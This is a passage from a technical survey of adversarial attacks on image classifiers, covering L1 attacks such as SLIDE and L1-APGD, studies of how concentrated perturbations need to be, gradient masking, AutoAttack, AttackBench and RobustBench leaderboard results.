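Croce and Hein worked out the exact projection onto the part of the ball inside the box. Let $v$ be the proposed perturbation, and let $r_i$ be the room that coordinate $i$ has before it reaches the wall of the box in the direction of $v_i$. The exact projection keeps the sign of each change and sets its size to

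$$|\delta_i| = \max\big(0, \, \min(|v_i| - \lambda, \; r_i)\big) .$$

If the changes fit the budget with $\lambda = 0$, the attacker is done. Otherwise, the attacker again chooses $\lambda$ so that the changes add up to $\varepsilon$. An algorithm that sorts the coordinates finds this value in about the same time as an ordinary L1 projection.

Here is an example with three coordinates and a budget of 1, where the first coordinate is close to the wall:

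| | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed change | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| Room inside the box | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | |
| After L1 projection | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.0 |
| After clipping as well | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Exact projection | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Projecting and clipping leaves 40% of the budget unused and undoes the change to the third coordinate. The exact projection accounts for the limit on the first coordinate from the start, so it can shrink the other two less.

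Croce and Hein prove that projecting onto the L1 ball and then clipping to the box never gives a larger total change than the exact projection. The total is strictly smaller whenever the L1 projection lands outside the box and the exact projection would use the full budget. The attack then keeps falling back into the interior of the allowed set, which makes parts of the set near its edge hard to reach. In their simulations, this happened most with sparse steps of fewer than about 50 coordinates, and SLIDE's steps use 31. On two CIFAR-10 models, switching to the exact projection improved nearly every attack they tried, though it improved SLIDE only slightly.

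### The best step inside the box

The box also changes which step is best. For a linear score, the attacker should rank the coordinates by the size of their weights, largest first, and move each in turn to the edge of the box until the budget runs out. The last coordinate may move only part of the way.

With the same weights $(3, -2, 1, 0)$, a budget of 1 and pixel values of $(0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5)$, the attacker can raise the first coordinate by only 0.3 and lower the second by 0.6, which leaves 0.1 for raising the third. The score rises by $0.9 + 1.2 + 0.1 = 2.2$. Without the box constraint, the attacker would gain 3 by using the whole budget on the first coordinate, which would raise that pixel to 1.7, above the maximum of 1.

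If pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a coordinate can change by 0.5 on average, so the best step should involve roughly $2\varepsilon$ coordinates. Croce and Hein derive the exact expected number under this assumption. For $\varepsilon = 12$ on CIFAR-10 it is about 24.7, slightly above $2\varepsilon$ because the last coordinate usually changes by less than it could. They also prove a simple lower bound of $(\lfloor 3\varepsilon \rfloor + 1)/2$, which is 18.5 here. The best step therefore changes many more coordinates than the textbook formula, which changes only one, and this partly justifies SLIDE's choice to spread its steps.

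The best number of coordinates to change at each step depends on the image and the gradient, but SLIDE always changes a fixed percentage. On a network trained to resist L-infinity attacks, SLIDE reduced accuracy to 14.2% when it changed 1% of the coordinates at each step, compared with 34.0% when it changed 0.1% and 59.4% when it changed 10%. The default of 1% gave the strongest attack on eight of twelve models, but 3% was better on three others and 0.1% was better on one.

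### L1-APGD

Croce and Hein's own attack, L1-APGD, takes the same kind of step as SLIDE but adjusts the step size and the number of coordinates per step as it runs. Like the automatic version of PGD they had already built for L2 and L-infinity, it is meant to work without tuning for each model.

The attack starts by changing a fifth of all coordinates at each step, or about 614 on CIFAR-10. Changing only 25 would be closer to the theory but too slow for an attack with a hundred steps. After every 4% of the steps, the attack counts how many coordinates differ between the best image so far and the original, and divides this count by 1.5 to set how many it changes at each step from then on. The steps thus become sparser as the best perturbation does. Towards the end they change around $2\varepsilon$ coordinates on average, although the attack doesn't enforce this number.

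The step size starts at $\varepsilon$, the full radius of the ball. If the number of coordinates has fallen by 5% or less since the last check, the search has probably settled in one region, so the attack divides the step size by 1.5, down to a minimum of $\varepsilon/10$. If this number has fallen by more, the step size returns to $\varepsilon$ and the search continues from the best image found.

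The most damaging perturbations probably lie on the edges and corners of the allowed set, and a search confined to that set may need many steps to find them. In a larger ball, the same points are in the interior and easier to reach. L1-APGD therefore runs the first 30% of its steps with a budget of $3\varepsilon$, the next 30% with $2\varepsilon$ and the last 40% with the real budget of $\varepsilon$. Each time the budget shrinks, it projects the result onto the smaller set and continues from there.

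Croce and Hein tested the attack on twelve CIFAR-10 models, using 1,000 images and a budget of 12. With 100 steps, it reduced accuracy more than every other gradient-based attack on eleven of them. On the two models where they compared a simpler version that stayed within $\varepsilon$ throughout with SLIDE, the simpler version was stronger after 25 steps than SLIDE was after 100.

Five of the models came with published L1 accuracies, which the new evaluation lowered:

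| How the developers trained the model | Reported accuracy | SLIDE | L1-APGD | L1-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three norms, with learned noise | 55.0% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 51.9% |
| Three norms, average loss | 54.0% | 52.3% | 46.8% | 46.8% |
| Three norms, worst norm at each step | 53.0% | 51.7% | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| L-infinity, with contrastive learning | 81.2% | 19.9% | 15.4% | 15.1% |
| L-infinity, with momentum contrast | 59.6% | 13.9% | 7.7% | 7.6% |

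SLIDE and L1-APGD each had ten runs of 100 steps per image, with L1-APGD's runs divided between two losses. Croce and Hein had to train their own copy of the contrastive-learning model with the original code. SLIDE alone produces most of the very large falls in accuracy in the last two rows, so the original evaluations must have been weak even by the standards of 2019. The first three rows are a better measure of L1-APGD, which lowered accuracy there by three to six percentage points more than SLIDE did.

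### L1-AutoAttack

The final column of the table shows results for L1-AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks with fixed settings, modelled on the AutoAttack ensemble for L2 and L-infinity. The four attacks are L1-APGD with the cross-entropy loss, L1-APGD with a targeted loss based on logit differences, the targeted version of FAB, and an L1 version of Square Attack. Square Attack needs no gradients. It tries random square-shaped changes, using up to 5,000 queries per image, and keeps those that reduce the margin.

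Croce and Hein again had to account for the box constraint when they adapted Square Attack to L1. The original version creates a perturbation on the surface of the ball and clips it to the box, which worked badly. They instead made the proposed perturbation three times larger and then applied the exact projection, which gave sparser and more effective changes.

On most models, the ensemble did little better than L1-APGD alone. Adding the other attacks helped more against one network, whose design gives attackers misleading gradients. Its accuracy was 27.2% under L1-APGD with both losses, 78.6% under FAB and 20.2% under Square Attack. The four attacks succeeded on partly different images, so together they reduced its accuracy to 16.9%.

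To check L1-AutoAttack, Croce and Hein combined five L1 attacks from outside the ensemble, including EAD and SLIDE, by taking the worst result for the model on each image. L1-AutoAttack matched or beat this combination on eight of the twelve models with less than half the computation. On the other four, model accuracy was at most 0.7 percentage points higher under L1-AutoAttack.

### Training against L1 attacks

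Adversarial training under L1 worked poorly before 2021. One group reported that a CIFAR-10 network trained with L1 PGD had robust accuracy below 8% at an L1 budget of 12, and that the most L1-robust models had come from training against several norms together.

Croce and Hein reproduced the failure by training a network with ten-step SLIDE. At first, the network became more robust to both SLIDE and a 100-step L1-APGD attack. Around the 4,000th training step, its accuracy fell close to zero under L1-APGD but stayed high under SLIDE. Mądry and colleagues had seen something similar with networks trained on one-step FGSM examples, but SLIDE takes ten steps, so the number of steps cannot be the whole explanation. Croce and Hein suspect that SLIDE's perturbations all have similar sparsity, and that the network learns to resist only perturbations of that kind.

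Their results fit this hypothesis but don't settle it. Changing 5% of the coordinates per step instead of 1% prevented the collapse, but the network reached only about 50% robust accuracy. Tramèr and Boneh had also noticed the overfitting and dealt with it by choosing the percentile at random and taking 20 steps. Training with ten steps of L1-APGD gave a network with 87.1% accuracy on unaltered images and 60.3% under L1-AutoAttack, eight points more than the next best model. The five other attacks together lowered the robust accuracy to 59.7%, so the network may have overfitted slightly to the attack it trained on.

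### How concentrated L1 perturbations need to be

An L1 budget permits large changes to a few coordinates, and L1 attacks do make them. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) tested whether the attacks need these large changes. They capped the change to any one coordinate at $c$ while keeping the L1 budget the same, and lowered $c$ in stages from 1, which has no effect, to 64/255, 32/255 and eventually 2/255.

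Shirian and colleagues enforced the cap with the same exact projection as Croce and Hein, except that each coordinate can now move only to the edge of its valid range or by $c$, whichever is smaller. The attacks apply this projection after every step, so when one coordinate reaches its limit, the attacker can use the remaining budget on others. They changed nothing else in the attacks. They ran L1-APGD, SLIDE and the L1 version of FMN on two standard networks for each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which gives 18 settings. The main L1 budgets were 4 for the two CIFAR datasets and 20 for ImageNet.

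For each setting, they then picked the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the attack's original success rate. The results for two of the networks were:

| Network | Attack | Cap | Success without cap | Success with cap | Fall in median peak change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | L1-APGD | 16/255 | 96.0% | 92.7% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | SLIDE | 32/255 | 90.8% | 88.6% | 56% |
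| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | FMN | 16/255 | 96.0% | 92.3% | 73% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | L1-APGD | 4/255 | 89.0% | 85.0% | 97% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | SLIDE | 8/255 | 86.3% | 83.4% | 80% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | FMN | 8/255 | 89.7% | 88.8% | 84% |

In all 18 settings, the attack kept at least 95% of its original success with its peak change capped at 32/255 or less. The median attack kept 97% of its success, while the median peak change fell by 80%. The 97% partly follows from the rule for selecting caps, which required at least 95%, so the size of the caps is more informative. Half the settings needed a cap no larger than 8/255, the usual L-infinity budget for CIFAR-10. When Shirian and colleagues required 99% of the original success instead, the median cap rose to 32/255.

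A capped attack might look less concentrated only because it uses less of its budget. The uncapped attacks were therefore rerun on the same images, each with exactly the total change that the capped attack had used. For L1-APGD on CIFAR-10, the median peak change was 0.31 without the cap and 0.06 with it. On ImageNet, it was 0.46 without the cap and 0.016 with it.

The capped perturbations are still sparse in one sense. Shirian and colleagues measure spread by the effective support, $\|\delta\|_1^2 / \|\delta\|_2^2$, which equals $m$ if $m$ coordinates change by the same amount and the rest don't change. In the comparison with equal totals, the cap raised the effective support from 37 to 90 of the 3,072 coordinates on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it rose from 215 to 1,770, a little over 1% of the coordinates. Successful L1 attacks on standard networks therefore change a small share of the image,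 but don't have to change any part of it by much.

### Clipping afterwards and other controls

An attacker could also impose the cap by running an ordinary L1 attack and clipping the result. On 4,750 CIFAR-10 images with a cap of 16/255, L1-APGD succeeded 46.7% of the time after clipping and 92.2% when it searched within the cap. For FMN, the success rates were 3.8% and 91.9%. Clipping probably reduces FMN's success more because FMN is a minimum-norm attack, so removing almost any part of its perturbation moves the image back across the boundary. A test that only clips finished perturbations would have wrongly suggested that L1 attacks depend on large changes.

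The capped attacks occasionally succeeded more often than the uncapped ones. This would be impossible for a perfect attack, because every perturbation allowed under a cap is also allowed without it. On a vision transformer for ImageNet, L1-APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.8% with a cap of 32/255, so the uncapped search missed many successful perturbations. With the selected cap of 4/255 on this network, L1-APGD's success rate was 106% of its uncapped rate but only 85% of its best rate. On ResNet-50, the advantage of a 64/255 cap shrank from 4 percentage points to 2 with five runs instead of one.

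SLIDE's uncapped runs used the original projection followed by clipping, while its capped runs used the exact projection. Because the exact projection is better, the figures may understate the harm done by the cap.

### Adversarially trained models

The pattern was less consistent when Shirian and colleagues attacked four adversarially trained models with L1-APGD and SLIDE. On Croce and Hein's L1-trained network, L1-APGD still worked with a cap of 32/255. On a network trained against all three norms, both attacks needed a cap of 64/255, and the median peak change fell by only 9% for L1-APGD and 1% for SLIDE.

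The other two were transformers trained against L-infinity attacks, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet. On both, L1-APGD lost more than 5% of its success under every cap tested, even 64/255. This is plausible because training against L-infinity attacks makes a network resist small changes to any number of pixels but leaves it vulnerable to large changes to a few. To keep its loss to 5% or less, SLIDE needed a cap of 64/255 on CIFAR-10 but only 4/255 on ImageNet.

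These results are based on far fewer successful attacks than the results for standard networks. At the main budget, L1-APGD fooled the L1-trained network on only 8.65% of images. SLIDE fooled the ImageNet transformer on 6.02%, or about 44 images, so its low cap there may mean little.

### Norms between L1 and L2

If L1 perturbations need not be concentrated, the L1 norm may not be the best way to get sparse ones. Duhme and colleagues tested this by varying the parameter $p$ from 1 to 2. They attacked nine network architectures on four image datasets, and for each combination of network, dataset and $p$, they chose the budget that reduced accuracy to a third of its original value. This made all the attacks about equally effective, so they could compare the shapes of the perturbations.

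L1-APGD was used for $p = 1$, and Auto-Frank-Wolfe (AFW) for larger values. AFW finds the point within both the ball and the image box that is best under a linear approximation of the objective, then moves towards it. It needs no projection but works only for $p$ above 1, so it was also run at $p = 1.01$ to approximate L1.

They measured sparsity with the Hoyer measure and the Gini index. Economists use the Gini index to measure inequality of wealth, and here it is high when a few coordinates account for most of the change. Averaged over networks and datasets, sparsity peaked near $p = 1.3$, not at $p = 1$. They also measured how smoothly the perturbation varies from pixel to pixel, and smoothness stopped improving at about $p = 1.4$. The best compromise between sparsity and smoothness was at a $p$ of 1.3 to 1.5, near the lower end for convolutional networks and higher for most transformers.

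The peak in sparsity at $p = 1.3$ is weaker evidence against L1 than it seems, because the attack algorithm changes from AFW at $p = 1.01$ to L1-APGD at $p = 1$. Duhme and colleagues give this change as the main reason why sparsity does not keep rising as $p$ approaches 1. Measured by the number of changed pixels, L1-APGD's perturbations were less sparse than AFW's at $p = 1.01$ for most networks. For the Gini and Hoyer measures, the paper describes L1-APGD as the sparser attack in one place and AFW in another.

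Which of two perturbations is sparser can depend on the measure. Suppose one perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image changes 10 coordinates by 0.5 and another 1,000 by 0.001, while a second changes 100 coordinates by 0.06. Both have an L1 norm of 6. The first is much less sparse by the L0 count, because it changes about ten times as many coordinates, but it is sparser by the Hoyer score, which is 0.95 for the first and 0.83 for the second.

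Duhme and colleagues trained networks on adversarial examples with $p$ drawn at random between 1 and 2. After this training, successful attacks with $p$ near 1 changed almost every pixel, and Duhme and colleagues conclude that the training protects particularly well against sparse attacks. This conclusion has the same problem, because the L0 count includes changes too small to matter, and neither L1-APGD nor AFW tries to keep that count low. An attack designed to change as few pixels as possible might still have found a sparse perturbation.

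## False robustness and how attacks are tested

A failed attack does not prove that a model is robust. Several defences looked strong only because their developers tested them with attacks that happened to fail.

### Defensive distillation

In 2016 defensive distillation seemed to solve most of the problem. It cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The method trains two networks of the same size and uses a softmax with a temperature $T$:

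$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)/T}} .$$

A higher temperature spreads the probabilities more evenly over the classes. The steps are:

1. Train the first network with the temperature set to, say, 100.
2. Record the probabilities it gives for each training image at that temperature. For a handwritten 7, these might be 80% for a 7 and 20% for a 1.
3. Train the second network to reproduce these probabilities, also at a temperature of 100.
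4. Use the second network at the normal temperature of 1.

The developers hoped the softer labels would reduce overfitting and so reduce the network's blind spots. On MNIST, the success rate of an attack that changes a few pixels fell from 91% at a temperature of 1 to 24% at 5 and 0.5% at 100.

Carlini and Wagner traced the effect to the temperature change in the last step. During training, the softmax divides the logits by 100, so the network learns to make them about 100 times larger. At a temperature of 1, the division stops, but the logits stay large. The mean L1 norm of the logits was 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on a distilled one.

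Suppose the true class leads the next one by 5 on an ordinary network. The runner-up then has a probability of about 0.7%. With a lead of 500, its probability is about $10^{-217}$. The smallest positive number that a 32-bit format can hold is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{j \neq y} p_j \, \big(\nabla f_j(x) - \nabla f_y(x)\big) ,$$

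and every term contains the probability of a wrong class. When all of these are zero, the gradient is zero too, and the attacker has no direction to follow. The adversarial examples are still there. Dividing all the logits by 100 would change the probabilities but not which class has the highest score, so it would leave every decision boundary in the same place.

In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) divided the logits by the temperature before computing gradients and made two other small changes to the few-pixel attack. On a distilled network, the modified attack produced the chosen wrong class for 96.4% of images, changing 36 pixels on average. On an ordinary network it succeeded 86% of the time with 45 pixels, though they had tuned it for the distilled one.

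Zero gradients don't explain every failure. One version of the few-pixel attack used the logits directly, so its gradients did not vanish, but it still failed because it gave equal weight to changes in every class's logit. It would reject a pixel that raised the target class by 10 if the same pixel raised the least likely class by 15, even though that class had no chance of being predicted. Larger logits made this problem worse. FGSM still failed after the division by 100, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

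Carlini and Wagner's own L2 and L-infinity attacks, which minimise a difference between logits, succeeded on every image. With random targets, the mean L2 distance was 2.2 on the distilled MNIST network and 1.76 on the ordinary one. On CIFAR-10, the distances were 0.60 and 0.33. They concluded that distillation added almost no value, which slightly overstates the result for CIFAR-10, where the distance rose by about 80%. But when they varied the distillation temperature from 1 to 100 on MNIST, its correlation with the mean distance was only −0.05, even though the older attack failed more often as the temperature rose.

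Carlini and Wagner also attacked the distilled network without using its gradients. They made adversarial digits on an ordinary network, raising the constant $\kappa$ in their objective so that the wrong class had to win by a large margin. At $\kappa = 40$, all of these digits fooled the distilled network. For transfer between two ordinary networks, $\kappa = 20$ was enough. They recommended this transfer test for any new defence because it works even if the defence blocks gradients completely.

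### Gradient masking

Defensive distillation is a case of gradient masking, in which a model still has adversarial examples but its gradients don't help an attacker find them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on gradient masking. New attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partially. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on masking.

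They described three causes, each with its own remedy:

- **Steps without a useful gradient.** A defence might round every pixel value to a few coarse levels before classifying the image. The gradient of rounding is zero almost everywhere. The attacker runs the real model forwards but uses a smooth substitute when computing the gradient, for example by treating the rounded value as equal to the original. This trick is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).
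- **Randomness.** If the defence resizes the image or adds noise differently each time, one gradient describes only one random draw. The attacker averages the gradient over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT).
- **Very long computations.** A defence that processes the image many times before classifying it behaves like an extremely deep network, and its gradient can shrink to nothing or grow without limit. A change of variables can often avoid computing the gradient through the whole process.

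Test results that violate any of the following expectations are warning signs of masking. Iterative attacks should do better than one-step attacks, and white-box attacks better than black-box ones, because the stronger attacker can always do what the weaker one does. Random sampling should not find errors that a gradient attack missed. An attack with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed, since it can replace the image with a picture of something else. *Auto-ART* (2026), a tool for testing robustness, checks for masking before it runs the main attacks. One check compares white-box and black-box results, with a discrepancy threshold of 0.15.

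Passing these checks does not rule out masking. A more demanding test is an adaptive attack, which is designed around how a particular defence works. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences this way, although their developers had also tried to test them adaptively. Adaptive attacks take time and skill, and their results are hard to compare because two experts may design different attacks for the same defence. Researchers therefore also wanted a standard test that anyone could run.

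### A step size that adjusts itself

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built such a test, called AutoAttack, for L-infinity and L2. They started with PGD and found two faults in it that had misled earlier evaluations. One was the fixed step size, which the researcher had to choose for each model. With most choices the loss stopped rising after a few steps, so running the attack longer hardly helped.

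Their version, Auto-PGD (APGD), needs only the number of steps. It first computes an ordinary PGD step, which leads to a point $z$, and then mixes this step with the previous one:

$$x^{k+1} = P\big( x^k + 0.75\,(z - x^k) + 0.25\,(x^k - x^{k-1}) \big) ,$$

where $P$ is the projection onto the permitted set. The step size starts at $2\varepsilon$, the full width of the L-infinity ball, so early steps can cross the whole set. At certain checkpoints, the attack halves the step size if either of two things has happened:

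- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The attack did not reduce the step size at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since.

After each halving, the search resumes from the best image found so far. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 steps. The long first stage leaves time to explore, and the later checkpoints are closer together because small steps are meant to refine one solution. If the step size were halved at every checkpoint, it would end at $\varepsilon/128$.

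Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models trained for L-infinity robustness. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. The average differences were small, though, with accuracy averaging 54.00% under APGD and 54.84% under the version of PGD that was most often the strongest. Most of the models on which APGD did worse had masked gradients, and on these PGD did best with the largest step size tested.

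### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

The other fault was the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can vanish when the logits are very large, as in defensive distillation. Ordinary training can also produce such logits, even without a temperature. On one CIFAR-10 network with 81.30% accuracy, nearly every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero, and APGD with this loss reduced accuracy only to 79.67%. With a better loss, APGD reduced it to 41.16%.

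The Carlini–Wagner objective avoids most of the trouble because it uses the margin, but the margin also grows when all the logits grow. Croce and Hein divided it by another difference between logits to get the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

$$\text{DLR}(x) = -\frac{f_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x)}{f_{(1)}(x) - f_{(3)}(x)} .$$

Here $f_{(1)}$ and $f_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. Suppose the three highest logits are 5, 3 and 1, and the true class has the 5. The loss is $-(5-3)/(5-1) = -0.5$. Multiplying every logit by 100 gives $-200/400$, which is also $-0.5$. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the loss either, because the constant cancels in both differences. Neither operation changes the class the model predicts.

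The denominator uses the third-highest logit because, with the second-highest, it would equal the numerator for every correctly classified image, and the loss would be stuck at $-1$. With the third-highest, the loss is between $-1$ and 0 while the answer is correct and becomes positive only after an error. A targeted version replaces the highest logit among the wrong classes with the target class's logit, and the third-highest logit with the average of the third and fourth.

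On the 43 models, changing the loss strengthened the attack more than changing the step rule. Average accuracy under APGD was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the Carlini–Wagner loss and 48.53% with DLR. On individual models, accuracy was up to 21 points higher with the Carlini–Wagner loss than with DLR, and never more than 5 points lower. For models trained under L2, the choice of loss made little difference.

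### The four attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs four attacks with the same settings on every model:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps.
- APGD with the targeted DLR loss, for 100 steps against each of the nine most likely wrong classes.
- The targeted version of FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, also against nine classes.
- Square Attack, with 5,000 queries.

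Square Attack, which is also part of L1-AutoAttack, is a random search that doesn't use gradients. In the L-infinity version, each proposal sets the change in each colour channel of a randomly chosen square patch of the image to $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$. The squares shrink as the search goes on. Gradient masking cannot mislead the attack directly, because a model whose gradient is zero still gives different scores for different images.

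An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. The results on five CIFAR-10 networks show why Croce and Hein did not rely on one attack:

| Defence | Reported accuracy | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
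| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 64.42% | 37.29% | 38.48% | 59.12% | 36.64% |
| Neural level sets | 43.17% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 15.5% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |

FAB fooled the k-winners-take-all network on none of the images the network had classified correctly, while Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 20.44%. On the Jacobian network, Square Attack was by far the weakest attack. Across all the models, the largest gap behind the best single attack was 89 points for APGD with cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and no more than 12 for APGD with DLR.

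Square Attack was usually the strongest on MNIST. It reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network to 88.56%, while each version of APGD reduced it only to 90.57%. The difference is probably due to the thresholds in that network's first layer.

### What happened to the published results

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components, mostly from recent conference papers. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models, and more than 30 for eight of those. For most of the others it was a few points. The remaining model's robust accuracy was 0.03 points higher under AutoAttack than in its paper, which had used a version of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

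The largest fall was on MNIST, where one network's accuracy dropped from a reported 64.25% to 0%. On CIFAR-10, several defences that were said to beat Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network turned out to be less robust than it. The accuracy of feature scattering, for example, fell from a reported 60.6% to 36.64%, compared with 44.04% for the older network.

For random defences, Croce and Hein averaged the gradient over 20 draws at each step, as EOT requires. They left out FAB because its adversarial examples are so close to the boundary that a little randomness can stop them from working. In all nine tests of such defences, they measured a lower accuracy than had been reported, and in seven the difference was more than 10 points. In one test, the reported accuracy was 47.6% and they measured 9.9%.

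These results narrow the conjecture that a network that withstands PGD will withstand all first-order attacks. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, APGD with cross-entropy gave an accuracy within 0.7 points of the full ensemble's, so PGD was a fair test there. On other adversarially trained networks, the same attack often overestimated accuracy by 2 to 4 points, and on other kinds of defence it sometimes missed nearly all the errors. APGD, DLR and FAB are themselves first-order attacks, so most of the failures came from the loss and the search procedure rather than from a limit of gradient-based attacks. Plain PGD is therefore not a sufficient test of a new defence.

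Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for new defences and did not claim that it was the strongest attack. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of the k-winners-take-all network to 18.50%, and thirty restarts of Square Attack together with one of APGD later lowered it to 7.40%.

### Measuring how good an attack is

While AutoAttack tests models, Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to test attacks, because the papers introducing new attacks had each used different models, settings and amounts of computation to compare them with older ones. AttackBench gives each attack at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image and records the smallest successful perturbation it finds, even if the attack returns a different one. For attacks with a fixed perturbation budget, it searches for the smallest budget at which they succeed.

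For each attack, the benchmark draws a curve of the model's accuracy against the budget. A better attack makes the curve fall sooner and leaves a smaller area under it. Cinà and colleagues compare this area, $A$, with the area $A^*$ under the curve of an imaginary best attack, which uses the smallest perturbation that any tested attack found for each image. The optimality score is

$$\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*} ,$$

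where $\rho$ is the accuracy on unaltered images and $\varepsilon_0$ is the budget at which the best attack brings accuracy to zero. A perfect match scores 1, and an attack that never succeeds within $\varepsilon_0$ scores 0.

Suppose a model classifies three images correctly, and the smallest known perturbations have sizes 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. Then $\varepsilon_0$ is 0.9, and $A^*$ is the average of the three sizes, 0.5. An attack that finds perturbations of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 has an area of 0.6 and scores $(0.9 - 0.6)/(0.9 - 0.5) = 0.75$. It succeeds on every image, so its final success rate would not show that two of its perturbations are larger than the smallest known ones. Averaging the score over several models gives the attack's global optimality.

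The benchmark covers 20 attacks in 102 implementations, from six software libraries and the original authors' code. The highest global scores on five CIFAR-10 models were:

| Norm | Implementations | First | Second | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 6 | σ-zero, 98.4% | FMN, 85.3% | PDPGD, 39.3% |
| L1 | 21 | PDPGD, 93.2% | L1-APGD, 90.9% | EAD, 70% |
| L2 | 42 | DDN, 92.9% | APGD, 92.9% | FMN, 90.8% |
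| L-infinity | 33 | APGD with targets, 97.6% | APGD, 97.5% | PDPGD, 90.8% |

PDPGD adjusts the perturbation and the weight on its penalty together. σ-zero is a 2024 attack for the L0 count. On four ImageNet models, σ-zero again ranked first under L0 and DDN again ranked first under L2, while APGD ranked first under L1 and L-infinity.

Under L2 and L-infinity, a researcher could pick any of the top five attacks and get similar results. Under L0, the second-best attack was 13 points behind, so a poor choice of attack could make a model look much more robust to sparse changes than it is. The small number of L0 attacks exaggerates the drop to fifth place, since fifth out of six is close to last. It also makes σ-zero's score less informative, because the imaginary best attack is only as good as the attacks in the pool, and with so few competitors σ-zero probably supplied most of the imaginary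 attack's perturbations.

Nearly all the top attacks discard the length of the gradient, as PGD does, and none of the first-place attacks uses a fixed step size. Momentum and optimisers such as Adam are less common among the top attacks. The benchmark leaves out gradient-free attacks, so it can't show how often Square Attack would have done better.

### The same attack in different software

Two programs that implement the same attack can give very different results. The original code for L1-APGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10, while the version in the Art library scored about 26%. Art's version makes five random starts by default, while the original makes one, so Art's version used up its 2,000 passes before it could try smaller budgets. The gap would probably be smaller with unlimited computation.

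Cinà and colleagues ran every attack with its default settings. On ImageNet, the original code for APGD scored 36.2% under L2 and 39.1% under L-infinity, while the version in the AdvLib library scored 95.9% and 97%. The original used the cross-entropy loss by default and AdvLib used DLR, and this one difference accounts for the gap of almost 60 points.

They also found that one library's DeepFool crashed on certain class labels and that another's L0 version of FMN crashed during projection. Crashes are easier to notice than poor default settings, which weaken the attack and raise the model's reported robustness without raising an error.

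### RobustBench in 2026

RobustBench applies AutoAttack to every model on its leaderboards. To keep this test reliable, Croce and colleagues accept only defences that have generally nonzero gradients, produce their output without randomness, and do not run an optimisation loop for each image. Defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. The leaderboards also accept results from adaptive attacks, and rank each model by the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

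The leading models in its 2026 listings are:

| Dataset and norm | Budget | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

Mądry and colleagues' network, at 44.04%, is now 79th on the CIFAR-10 list for L-infinity. All the leaders use adversarial training, and the recent gains on CIFAR-10 came largely from bigger networks and more training images. The L-infinity leader, a very wide network from 2024, was trained on the original dataset plus 300 million synthetic images. The L2 leader, from Wang et al.'s *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), was trained with extra images from a diffusion model, the kind of system behind many image generators.

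For 94 of the 98 defended networks on the CIFAR-10 L-infinity list, the lowest known accuracy is within half a point of AutoAttack's result. This is good evidence for AutoAttack, but weaker than it looks, because nobody may have tried an adaptive attack on many of these networks. The four exceptions include three that modify an existing adversarially trained network:

| Modification | Original network | Modified, AutoAttack | Modified, lowest known |
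|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on the 2024 leader | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on a 2023 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural differential equation | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

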